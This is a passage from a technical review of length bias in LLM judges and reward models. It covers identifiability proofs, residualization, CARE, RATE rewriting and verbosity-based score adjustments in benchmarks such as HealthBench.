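The table shows accuracy on a test set of human preferences, in which people chose the longer answer 58% of the time.

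| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary training | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, retrained | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 23.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen and from 33.2 to 2.7 points for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preference may depend on length, since people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. If it does, a correlation of zero would be the wrong target.

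Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter target. They sort answers into bins by length and train the reward model to give every bin the same distribution of rewards, not just the same average. They note that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to ignore length. For example, a reward model could overrate padding and underrate useful detail, and the two errors could cancel out in every bin.

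Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, train on edited answers instead. Some edits add or remove filler and repetition, which changes an answer's length but keeps its meaning. Others make the content worse at about the same length, for instance by removing details or substituting information.

Suppose a reward model prefers a longer answer, B, to a shorter one, A. One method shortens B to about A's length without changing its meaning. If the model then prefers A, its original choice counts as a preference for length. The method tests several edited versions of each pair and treats the pair as biased if more than half of the comparisons reverse the original verdict. For each biased pair, it adds the shortened B to the training data with A marked as the better answer. It also adds pairs in which the original answer should beat a degraded version of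 the same length.

This method assumes that an editor can change an answer's length without changing its content, not that long and short answers are equally good on average. Kim and colleagues use an automatic classifier to check that the edit preserves the meaning. The label on the shortened pair is a weaker point, because it comes from the reward model's reversed preference and not from a person. If the edit removed B's only warning, the reward model would be right to switch to A, but the new training pair would train it to treat A as better than the original B.

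## Can the judge's verdicts alone separate quality from length bias?

The judge's verdicts alone cannot separate quality from length bias. They show how often longer answers win, but those wins could come from better content, length bias or any mixture of the two. Every adjustment based on verdicts alone therefore depends on an assumption about how quality relates to length. Xu and colleagues prove this for a standard pairwise model, and the same argument applies to residualization.

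### The proof

Their model gives every answer its own quality *q* and one fixed value *x* for the feature that may bias the judge. This feature could be word count, but in most of their experiments *x* is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one. If the judge sees answer A first, the chance that it prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = σ( q_A − q_B + β · (x_A − x_B) + position term )

where β is the bias coefficient and the position term allows for a preference for whichever answer comes first.

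Now choose any number δ, add δ · x to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from the bias coefficient. Leaving out the position term, which stays the same, the expression in brackets becomes

(q_A + δx_A) − (q_B + δx_B) + (β − δ)(x_A − x_B) = q_A − q_B + β(x_A − x_B)

The terms with δ cancel, so the probability of every verdict stays the same. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. The verdicts identify the position term and, up to a constant shared by all answers, each answer's apparent quality, q + βx. They do not identify β or the qualities themselves.

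Two answers are enough to show the problem. The table gives three explanations for the same verdicts, ignoring position.

| Explanation | Quality of terse answer | Quality of elaborated answer | Bias towards elaboration | Chance that the elaborated answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | σ(0 − 1 + 1.5) = 62% |
| No bias | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | σ(1.5 − 1) = 62% |
| Bias against elaboration | 1 | 2.5 | −1 | σ(2.5 − 1 − 1) = 62% |

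The terse answer is better in the first row and worse in the other two. An evaluator who sees only that the elaborated answer wins 62% of the time cannot tell which of the three rows applies.

More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 62%, but they would not separate the three explanations, because all three predict exactly that figure. Comparing the two answers with others does not help either, because the same substitution works for every pair at once. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 pools of 16 to 80 answers. They set β to a range of values, refitted everything else each time, and measured how well the model fitted the verdicts. The fit was equally good for every value of β, to four decimal places. It varied just as little in the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

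As they acknowledge, statisticians have long known about this kind of problem. A study that follows workers for several years and estimates a separate baseline wage for each cannot estimate the effect of birthplace, because birthplace never changes and the baseline absorbs its effect. Position bias does not have this problem, because the judge can see the same two answers in both orders. Similarly, Xu and colleagues could estimate β once the judge compared terse and elaborated versions of the same content.

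Scores for single answers have the same ambiguity. Huang and colleagues' calibration method treats each score as the true reward plus a length bias, so adding any function of length to one and subtracting it from the other leaves every score unchanged. The split is unique only because they assume that answers of different lengths are equally good on average.

### How the prior determines the correction

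Statistical software will still report a value for the bias coefficient β if the evaluator supplies a prior, which specifies how plausible different values are before seeing the data. Xu and colleagues use bell-shaped priors centred on zero for the qualities and β. Among the combinations of qualities and β that fit the verdicts equally well, the software reports the one that the priors make most plausible.

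With a variance of 1 for the quality prior and τ² for the bias prior, and enough verdicts to determine apparent quality precisely, the estimate for *N* answers is

estimated β = N · Cov(apparent quality, x) / (N · Var(x) + 1/τ²)

This is the formula for the slope in linear residualization, except for the extra term 1/τ², which pulls the estimate towards zero. Quality is unrelated to elaboration under the priors, so any relation between apparent quality and elaboration counts as bias, apart from this small reduction.

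Xu and colleagues set τ² to 10. In a pool of 30 answers, half of them elaborated, N · Var(x) is 7.5 and 1/τ² is 0.1. The bias estimate is then 7.5/7.6, or about 99%, of the gap in average apparent quality between elaborated and terse answers, whatever caused the gap.

For the two answers in the table, the same settings give a β of 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42, which shrinks the elaborated answer's apparent lead of 0.5 to a quality lead of about 0.08. Under the strong-bias explanation, the terse answer should lead by 1, but no choice of τ² can produce that result. Even an extremely wide prior raises β only to 0.5, which makes the answers equal in quality.

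Estimating τ² from the verdicts does not solve the problem, because it only selects another explanation that fits them equally well. Xu and colleagues tried this and found no consistent improvement.

They also compared their model with ordinary length residualization. On their biased judges, both methods found 85% of the best answers on average, compared with 61% without correction. Their more elaborate model was no better at separating quality from bias, though it has other uses, such as correcting for position at the same time.

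In the earlier example, residualization likewise treated the whole slope of 0.5 points per 1,000 characters as bias, which cut answer B's lead over answer A from 0.6 to 0.1. The table shows what happens if part of the slope reflects real quality.

| Slope due to quality | Slope due to bias | B's lead after removing only the bias |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
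| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

If 0.3 of the slope is real quality, B's true lead is 0.4, not 0.1. In the first row, longer answers are worse on average, and A is better than B. All four rows fit the rewards equally well, so an evaluator who reports only the 0.1 has chosen the second row without evidence.

### Regressions that share a quality term

AlpacaEval's regression avoids the exact ambiguity because it uses one term for all of a model's answers, rather than a separate quality for each answer. Changing the length coefficient φ would require a different offsetting change in quality for each instruction, because the length differences vary. A single model term cannot provide all of those changes, so the verdicts can determine φ.

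However, φ equals length bias only under a further assumption. Let *u* be how much better or worse an answer is than the model and instruction terms predict. If every effect were a straight line, the regression would give

estimated φ = length bias + Cov(u, length difference) / Var(length difference)

The second part is zero only if the model's longer answers are no better or worse than its shorter ones, after accounting for the other terms.

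Longer answers could be better for two reasons. The extra words may improve them, for example by adding a missing step. In that case, φ can still be the causal effect of length on the verdict, but only part of that effect is bias. Alternatively, something else may make answers both longer and better. For example, a model that knows more about chemistry than about law may write longer and more accurate answers to chemistry questions. Cutting those answers to the baseline's length would not remove the advantage of that knowledge, so φ overestimates even the effect of length.

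The error can also go the other way. If a model rambles on questions it can't answer, its longer answers will tend to be worse. The estimated φ will then be too low and may hide a real length bias.

Dubois and colleagues describe the length-controlled win rate as an estimate of a direct effect, meaning the effect of switching models while length stays the same. This interpretation requires that nothing outside the regression makes answers both longer and better.

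In the earlier worked example, setting the length term to zero lowered the predicted win rate from 69% to 55%. If half of the φ of 0.8 came from better content, removing only the bias would give σ(0.2 + 0.4 × 0.76), or about 62%.

When length and quality vary together almost perfectly, even a shared model term is not enough to separate them. In Dubois and colleagues' truncation test, a poor model and a strong length effect would have produced nearly the same verdicts, so the result depended on the fitting penalty, which acted as a prior.

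Style control makes a similar assumption. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, presents it as an estimate of what preferences would be if every model had the same style. As with AlpacaEval, the length coefficient also includes the effect of any factor left out of the regression that tends to make answers both longer and better.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 127,092 votes on 116 chatbots from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Their statistical model included terms for length, formatting and language. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52%. They warn that longer answers may be more complete, so controlling for length can remove useful information about quality.

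The coefficients also depended on which other features were in the regression. Bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, but this fell to 11.0% when Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language. The regression had no measure of accuracy or completeness, so the remaining coefficients could include their effects.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured capability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together so readers can see which conclusions depend on the adjustment.

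### When correction helps

A correction that removes some real quality still improves the scores if it removes more error than it adds. Suppose again that 0.3 of the slope in the A and B example is quality and 0.2 is bias. B's true lead is then 0.4. The original lead of 0.6 is too high by 0.2, and the adjusted lead of 0.1 is too low by 0.3, so the correction makes this comparison less accurate. If the shares were reversed, B's true lead would be 0.3, and the correction would reduce the error from 0.3 to 0.2.

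Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations where they knew every answer's true quality. They gradually increased the correlation between quality and the feature that biased the judge, and measured how many of the best answers each ranking found. As the correlation rose, the benefit of correction fell steadily until the corrected ranking was worse than the uncorrected one.

The point of reversal ranged from a correlation of 0.22 to one of 0.60. It depended mainly on two things:

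- **Strength of the bias:** With a true bias coefficient of 0.5, correction began to do harm at a correlation of 0.22. With a coefficient of 3, it did so only at 0.60. A strongly biased judge has more error to remove, so evaluators can afford to lose more real quality.
- **Number of answers:** The reversal came at 0.22 with 15 answers and at 0.52 with 60. Small pools probably suffer more because an estimate from a few answers is less reliable.

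The choice of prior made little difference to the reversal point. Evaluators cannot use 0.22 or 0.60 as a cut-off for their own data, because they would need to know the strength of the bias and the correlation with true quality, and they cannot identify either from the verdicts alone.

Correction makes the ranking less accurate when the judge is unbiased. In another simulation, the uncorrected ranking found 86% of the best answers and the corrected one found 79%. In any finite pool, some of the elaborated answers will be better or worse by chance, and the correction removes part of that difference as if it were bias.

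In Xu and colleagues' pools for comparing fifteen real judges, elaboration was almost unrelated to quality, so the prior's assumption was nearly true. For the five judges that favoured elaboration most, correction raised the share of best answers found by 20 to 32 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's share rose from 50% to 82%. Only two of the five had enough pools for a significance test to detect an improvement, and both improved significantly. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly favoured terse answers, correction lowered the share from 93% to 87%.

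Xu and colleagues got less favourable results on existing datasets, where nobody had separated length from quality in advance. They used SummEval, which contains machine-written summaries with human ratings, and Nectar, which contains seven answers to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4. They also tested on LLMBar, the benchmark whose adversarial pairs contain an attractive but worse answer.

| Dataset | Measure | Without correction | With correction |
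|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Share of best summaries found | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | Share of best two answers found | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| LLMBar, Neighbor (adversarial) | Agreement with gold labels | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual (adversarial) | Agreement with gold labels | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, Natural (ordinary) | Agreement with gold labels | 0.94 | 0.93 |

On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher ratings, so a correction that treated length as irrelevant moved the ranking away from theirs. This is fairly good evidence that correction can remove credit for real quality, although the raters may have overvalued length themselves. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because its standard is another language model's ranking. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4 favours detail. If some of that preference is length bias, part of the apparent loss on Nectar may arise because the standard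 itself is biased.

The LLMBar results are consistent with the proof because Xu and colleagues fitted that correction with gold labels. They trained a logistic regression to predict the correct answer from the judge's verdict and the differences in length and formatting, then tested it on held-out pairs. The labels provided the missing information about whether longer answers were better.

The large gain on the Neighbor pairs is also weak evidence that the judge can identify correct answers. The longer answer was correct in only 13% of these pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would have scored about 87%, compared with 86% for the corrected judge. The regression may have learned mainly that short answers tend to win in this subset. That rule would fail on the Natural pairs, where the longer answer was correct 56% of the time.

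Together, the three datasets show that the same kind of correction can help or harm, depending on how length relates to quality in the task. Evaluators need evidence about that relation beyond the judge's verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction.

### Do several judges help?

Judges differ in their response to length, as Soumik's test on expanded answers showed, so comparing them might seem to reveal which are biased.

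Verdicts from several judges can show that their biases differ, but not which judge is unbiased. Suppose an elaborated answer appears to lead a terse one by 0.5 with one judge and trail it by 0.5 with another, and both judges respond equally to quality. Their bias coefficients must then differ by 1. If the coefficients are 1 and 0, the terse answer is better by 0.5, but if they are 0 and −1, the elaborated answer is better by 0.5. As with one judge, adding the same amount to both coefficients and adjusting the qualities to match leaves every verdict probability unchanged.

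Averaging does not remove a bias that most of the judges share. Soumik's five scores average about +0.18, so an equally weighted panel of those judges would still favour longer answers.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate quality from shared biases by examining how judges' scores vary together. Their method doesn't require knowing the biases in advance, but relies instead on assumptions about the judges.

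One version, CARE-SVD, works with numerical scores. It first measures how closely the scores of each pair of judges are related after accounting for the other judges. It then separates direct links between a few judges from the influence of hidden factors that affect many of them. Quality should be one of these factors, and a shared preference for length may be another. CARE-SVD treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each judge by how strongly that factor affects its scores.

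To identify the factors, CARE-SVD assumes that they are independent and that their patterns of influence across the judges are orthogonal. In the simplest orthogonal case, each judge responds to only one factor. The method can tolerate small departures from orthogonality, but both assumptions are doubtful for length. Length and quality are not independent if longer answers tend to be better, and judges can respond to both.

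The other version, CARE-Tensor, allows quality and the hidden bias to be correlated. In its basic form, quality and the bias each have two levels, high and low. The judges must fall into three groups whose scores are unrelated once quality and the bias are known. The method averages the products of three scores, one from each group, which can reveal patterns that pairs of scores do not. From these averages, it estimates how the judges score answers in each of the four combinations of quality and bias. These estimates don't show which combinations represent high quality, so the method identifies them using the strongest shared factor or some labelled examples.

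Zhao, Shin and colleagues tested CARE-SVD on a panel of ten language models and two people, to which they added artificial judges that responded to length or particular words. CARE-SVD found a quality factor and a separate length factor. On the length factor, the artificial length judge had a weight of 0.742, the small model Gemma-3-1B had 0.595, and the two people had weights below 0.08. Gemma's weight suggests that it responded strongly to length. The result is encouraging, but ordinary panels do not include a judge that responds only to length, and including one makes the length factor much easier to find.

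In the main experiments, CARE-SVD had the lowest error of the tested methods on all six datasets with numerical ratings. Either CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor was the most accurate on five of the six datasets with binary labels or preferences. The choice of version mattered on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, where CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time and CARE-SVD 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for a simple average of the judges. Zhao, Shin and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the method's settings, so the results did not come from judge scores alone.

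CARE-SVD can wrongly identify a shared bias as quality when the judges respond more strongly to the bias than to quality, because the bias is then the strongest factor. In a simulation of this case, its accuracy fell towards chance as the bias grew. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct groups of judges and used a small validation set to match its results to high and low quality.

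Two of CARE's authors later proved that judge scores alone are not enough even with unlimited data. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, consider judges whose scores depend on quality and one nuisance factor, such as length. The two factors are independent, equally strong and normally distributed. Two judges are enough for an example:

judge 1 = (quality + nuisance) / √2

judge 2 = (quality − nuisance) / √2

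Both judges respond to quality, but one is biased towards the nuisance factor and the other against it. Their scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The scores would have the same joint distribution if judge 1 measured only quality and judge 2 measured only the nuisance factor. The best estimate of quality weights the judges equally in the first case but gives judge 2 no weight in the second.

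CARE-SVD can avoid this ambiguity and separate the factors by assuming that they differ in strength. But it must still assume that the stronger factor is quality. Measuring the length of each answer would show which factor is related to length, but that factor could still be quality if longer answers are better.

CARE's results in Shin and Sala's own tests are more mixed. On Yelp reviews, CARE-SVD reduced the average error from 1.089 with simple averaging to 0.694. On HelpSteer2, a set of answers with human ratings, its error was slightly higher than simple averaging's (0.998 against 0.981). Averaging matched human preferences from MT-Bench 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CARE-SVD and 58.1% for CARE-Tensor. Shin and Sala therefore have the same judges score an answer before and after a rewrite intended to change only its presentation, which adds information that ordinary scores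 do not contain.

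## Which experiments can measure the effect of length?

To measure the effect of length, researchers need to compare a judge's scores for the same content at different lengths. They have produced these versions by writing the same content with and without empty elaboration, by having a language model rewrite existing answers, and by asking a model to answer the same question both briefly and in detail.

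Because the researchers make the change themselves, they know what caused any difference in score. In the linear model from the causal diagram, each experiment measures αγ + β, the total effect of added words. It isolates the length bias β only if the added text leaves the trait unchanged.

| Design | What stays the same | What must be true for the result to be length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Paired rendering | The factual statements in the answer | The elaboration neither adds to the trait nor takes away from it |
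| Rewriting twice | The topic and, as far as the rewriter manages it, the content | Side effects of rewriting cancel, and the longer version contains nothing more of value |
| Verbosity prompts | The question and the model that answers it | The instruction changes the number of words and nothing else that matters |

### Paired rendering

Xu and colleagues built pools of 30 answers from 15 sets of factual statements. They wrote each set once tersely and once with authoritative-sounding clauses that carry no information. Since both versions make the same true and false statements, the analysis gives them the same quality *q*. When the judge compares the two versions, *q* cancels:

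P(elaborated version wins) = σ( β + κ ) if the judge sees it first

P(elaborated version wins) = σ( β − κ ) if the judge sees it second

Here β is the bias towards elaboration and κ is the preference for whichever answer comes first. Suppose the elaborated version wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. Applying the inverse logistic function to these rates gives 1.5 and 0.5. Their average, 1.0, is β, and half their difference, 0.5, is κ.

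Comparing two versions of the same answer resolves the ambiguity in the earlier example, where an elaborated answer beat a terse answer with different content 62% of the time. Biases of 1.5, 0 and −1 explained that result equally well. If the evaluator also writes an elaborated version of the terse answer, that version should beat the original 82% of the time if the bias is 1.5, 50% if it is 0, and 27% if it is −1.

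Xu and colleagues collected 20,880 verdicts from four judges on six pools each and analysed them twice. They first gave every answer its own quality, which again left β undetermined in all 24 pools. When they instead gave both versions of the same content a shared quality, one value of β fit the verdicts best.

Xu and colleagues then varied the size of the pools and measured the evidence in nats. Nats compare how well two explanations fit the same data, using the natural logarithm of the probability each gives the data. An explanation one nat ahead makes the data about 2.7 times as probable, and one ten nats ahead makes them about 22,000 times as probable. They tried values of β up to one unit above and below the best estimate, refitted everything else each time, and recorded the gap between the best and worst fits.

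| Contents in each pool | Evidence about β, separate qualities | Evidence about β, shared quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

At 172.7 nats, the best value of β makes the verdicts about 10⁷⁵ times as probable as the worst value in that range.

Refitting the qualities when β changes affects the test's result. In an earlier version, Xu and colleagues changed β but kept the qualities fixed. The fit then became much worse even with separate qualities, which wrongly suggested that the verdicts contained evidence about β.

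Paired rendering also makes the result depend less on the prior. With 40 contents and a weak prior on quality, the estimate of β was on average within 0.09 of the estimate with no prior. A strong prior pulled the estimate towards zero, leaving it 0.66 away. Evaluators can avoid most of this error by choosing a weak prior.

All of this evidence depends on the two versions being equally good. If the elaboration is worth *g* to the reader, the experiment estimates β + *g* instead of β, and collecting more verdicts does not remove the error. The error can go in either direction. For example, if the definition of the trait counts the reader's time, an empty clause makes the answer slightly worse, so *g* is negative and the experiment understates the bias.

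Still, this assumption is easier to check than the one behind residualization. An evaluator can ask people whether the added clauses contribute anything. It is much harder to find out whether the longer answers in a large dataset are better on average than the shorter ones.

The estimate also applies only to the kind of text that the researchers added. GPT-4o-mini gives lower scores to obvious padding, so a β estimated from elaborated answers would have the wrong sign for padded ones. This β measures the effect per elaborated answer. To estimate the effect per word, researchers would need versions with several amounts of elaboration.

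### Rewriting an answer twice

Paired rendering works best with answers that researchers create from scratch. Reber and colleagues designed RATE for answers that already exist. A language model asked to lengthen an answer usually changes other things as well, so comparing the rewards for the two versions doesn't reliably isolate the effect of length.

In one example, the reward model ArmoRM gave 0.117 to a short, informal answer about the history of video games, written mostly without capital letters. After GPT-4o lengthened the answer, the reward rose to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened the long version again, the reward fell only to 0.147. Most of the original gain of 0.038 therefore came from changes that remained after the shortening, such as tidier writing. Only about 0.007 came from the difference between the long version and the reshortened one.

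RATE uses this second comparison for every answer:

- **If the original is short:** reward of the lengthened version − reward of that version after shortening it again
- **If the original is long:** reward of the shortened version after lengthening it again − reward of the shortened version

The average of these differences is the estimated effect of length. Both texts in each comparison have passed through the rewriter, so any general tidying affects both.

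Reber and colleagues list the rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from the same dataset, ELI5, which contains explanations for lay readers. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when each original is compared with a single rewrite, and 0.002 higher in RATE's comparison. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length on ArmoRM, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from the rewriting.

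To prove that the method can recover the true effect, Reber and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

reward = f(length, features that rewriting never changes) + h(side effects of rewriting)

They then make two assumptions. The side effects must follow the same distribution whether the rewriter lengthens or shortens the answer, and they must add the same amount to the reward of a long answer as to that of a short one. (The formula expresses the second assumption by adding the two parts.) The average difference is then

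f(long) − f(short) + average h − average h = f(long) − f(short)

The method would fail if, for example, GPT-4o corrected more spelling mistakes when lengthening answers than when shortening them. It would also fail if a reward model penalized mistakes more heavily in long answers.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a classifier that rates film reviews as positive or negative, where the effect of length should be roughly zero. They selected sets of reviews in which the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. When they simply compared long and short reviews, the estimated length effect grew across these sets. Estimates from a single rewrite were near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero throughout.

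For reward models that did well on RewardBench, the naive comparison gave much larger length effects than RATE. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than the naive comparison indicated, so a biased measurement can exaggerate both the length bias and the success of attempts to reduce it.

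The effect of length is harder to measure with RATE than the effect of most attributes. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else", which no rewriter can do exactly. If it adds an explanation when lengthening an answer and removes it when shortening, the explanation appears in only one of the two texts. Its value then does not cancel, and RATE includes it in the estimated effect of length.

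RATE therefore estimates how a reward model responds to the kind of long answer that this rewriter produces. A small effect could mean that the reward model ignores length, or that a reward for useful additions offset a penalty for padding. The result may also depend on the answers' original length, since lengthening a brief answer may add something it lacked and shortening a complete answer may remove something it needed, so Reber and colleagues calculate separate effects for originally short and originally long answers.

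### Rewriting tests on newer judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's rewriting method on answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions. They tested four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time.

However, some of the verbose versions may have been better. In one example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the verbose version adds that the exercise should be aerobic and last at least 30 minutes a day. The sentence is wordy, but those details could help a reader.

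Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had three people judge each pair and took the majority vote. They measured how often a model's choice differed from that vote, which can reveal errors that don't show up in overall rates. If a judge and the human majority each prefer the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, they could still disagree on up to 80. The LLM judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

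Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used similar rewrites in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* to test a new way of training reward models. Their method adds a training signal based on how well another network can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. The idea is that an answer should reflect what the user asked, whatever its length.

Lu and colleagues lengthened each answer, shortened it again, and checked which version the reward model rated higher. A model with no preference would score 50%. An ordinary reward model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 24.6%, and the newly trained one scored 48.0%. They do not specify which version counts as correct. If it is the shorter one, the ordinary model rated the longer version higher about three times in four. In either case, it had a clear preference that the new training nearly removed.

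This does not contradict the small effects that Reber and colleagues found. They measured the average size of the change in reward, whereas Lu and colleagues counted choices. When two versions are nearly identical apart from length, a small but consistent change in reward can decide most choices.

Lu and colleagues also compared the lengthened answer with a longer version that drifted off topic. Both texts were long, so the comparison tested whether the reward model responded to the content of the extra text. The ordinary reward model scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and the new one scored 64.2%. Removing the ordinary model's preference for length would not by itself have enabled it to distinguish the two texts.

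### Verbosity prompts in a clinical benchmark

Evaluators can also ask a model to write more or less and see how its score changes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) used such an experiment in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* to adjust the scores of ten models on medical questions in Chinese. An LLM judge checked each answer against criteria written by physicians. A model's score was the share of available points it earned, from 0 to 1, and an answer with a safety-critical error earned nothing.

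The experiment used two models, 284 standardized cases and 122 cases built from real laboratory reports. Each model answered every case three times. One prompt asked for a concise but complete interpretation, one just for an interpretation, and one for a detailed interpretation. From the concise prompt to the detailed one, the median answer length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max.

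For each model and type of case, Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the three pairs of average length and average score. The table gives the slopes in score points per 1,000 characters, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Standardized cases | Cases from laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 (0.056 to 0.104) | 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.060) | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.083) |

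All four slopes are clearly positive, with an average of about 0.058. Because the same model answered the same questions each time, the slopes cannot come from hard questions drawing longer answers or from better models writing more. But three points per line are too few to show whether the effect levels off.

Zhao and colleagues used the average slope to adjust every answer:

adjusted score = score − 0.0575 · (length − reference length) / 1,000

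The reference length is the median across all ten models, which is 1,151 characters for standardized cases and 1,730 for cases from laboratory reports. Adjusted scores cannot fall below zero, and answers with safety-critical errors stay at zero. The table shows five of the ten models on the standardized cases.

| Model | Average length in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
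| Baichuan-M4 | 1,173 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,181 | 0.453 | 0.407 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,655 | 0.448 | 0.426 |
| Kimi-K3 | 933 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 749 | 0.374 | 0.398 |

Doubao fell from second place to fourth, and Kimi rose from fourth to second. The adjusted and original rankings had a correlation of 0.93 on these cases and 1.00 on the laboratory cases. Most models were too far apart to change places, because the original scores on the standardized cases ranged from 0.29 to 0.66 and no adjustment was larger than 0.05. The stability of the rankings therefore does not show that the slope was right.

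The formula can also reward an answer just for being short. A nearly empty answer to a laboratory case would gain about 0.10 points even if it met none of the criteria, as long as it triggered no safety error. The lowest-scoring model averaged only 0.18 on these cases before adjustment. A long answer that meets no criteria loses nothing, because its score is already zero.

### OpenAI's length adjustment

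OpenAI uses the same approach for HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, and HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' use cases. The adjustment first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated a straight-line relation between length and score. For HealthBench Professional, scored from 0 to 100, the rule is

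adjusted score = original score − 1.47 · (length − 2,000) / 500

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. A longer answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above that length, and a shorter one gains points. OpenAI kept this rule in September for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which notes that the prompts do not tell models about the penalty. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell by about 3.5 points (1.47 × 1,185 / 500).

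| Model | Average length in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

The order of these seven models is the same before and after adjustment. The rate of 1.47 affects the gaps between them, but the reference length of 2,000 characters does not, because changing it would raise or lower every score by the same amount.

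On the original HealthBench, the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters, and the adjustment matters much more. Among the five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.1 had the highest original score, 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. The adjustment removed 13.3 points and left it last, at 50.9. Whether GPT-5.1 ranks first or last among these models therefore depends on whether that rate is appropriate.

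The same rule raises the scores of models that write short answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a version of GPT-5.6 Sol whose answers averaged 1,514 characters. Its HealthBench score rose from 52.1 to 55.0 with the rule applied.

The rates differ widely even between versions of the benchmark, with a penalty per 500 characters of 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Models already score about 95 on Consensus, so a longer answer can gain few points there, while scores on Hard are mostly between 20 and 45. Such a slope therefore depends on the judge, the criteria, and how many of the criteria a model has yet to meet.

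### Why a verbosity slope includes content

A model asked for more detail usually adds information as well as words. When a judge uses a rubric, the answer's score can rise only if the judge decides that the answer meets another criterion. That decision may be correct, for example if the answer now names a necessary test, or mistaken, for example if the judge gave credit for a vague sentence. A verbosity slope combines correct and mistaken score increases.

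In the bleach example, suppose a rubric gives one point for the warning about toxic gas and the judge applies it perfectly. A request for detail leads a model to add both the warning and the remark about clean tiles, so its answer gains 36 words and one point. The slope is one point per 36 words, even though the judge has no length bias.

An evaluator then uses that slope to adjust the scores of two other answers, each 18 words longer than the short one. The judge scores the answer that added only the warning one point above the short answer, and scores the answer that added only the remark the same as the short answer. The adjustment subtracts half a point from both. The judge never rewarded length, so the adjustment corrects no error and reduces the credit for a needed warning.

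Like an instrumental variable analysis, the experiment changes one thing (the prompt) to learn about the effect of another (the length). Dividing the change in score by the change in length gives the effect of length only if the prompt affects the score through length alone. A request for detail almost certainly breaks this condition. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their slope reflects changes in both length and content, and present the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis.

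Rubrics make the problem worse because they give most of their points for including something. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met these criteria more often, but were no more likely to meet criteria that require leaving something out.

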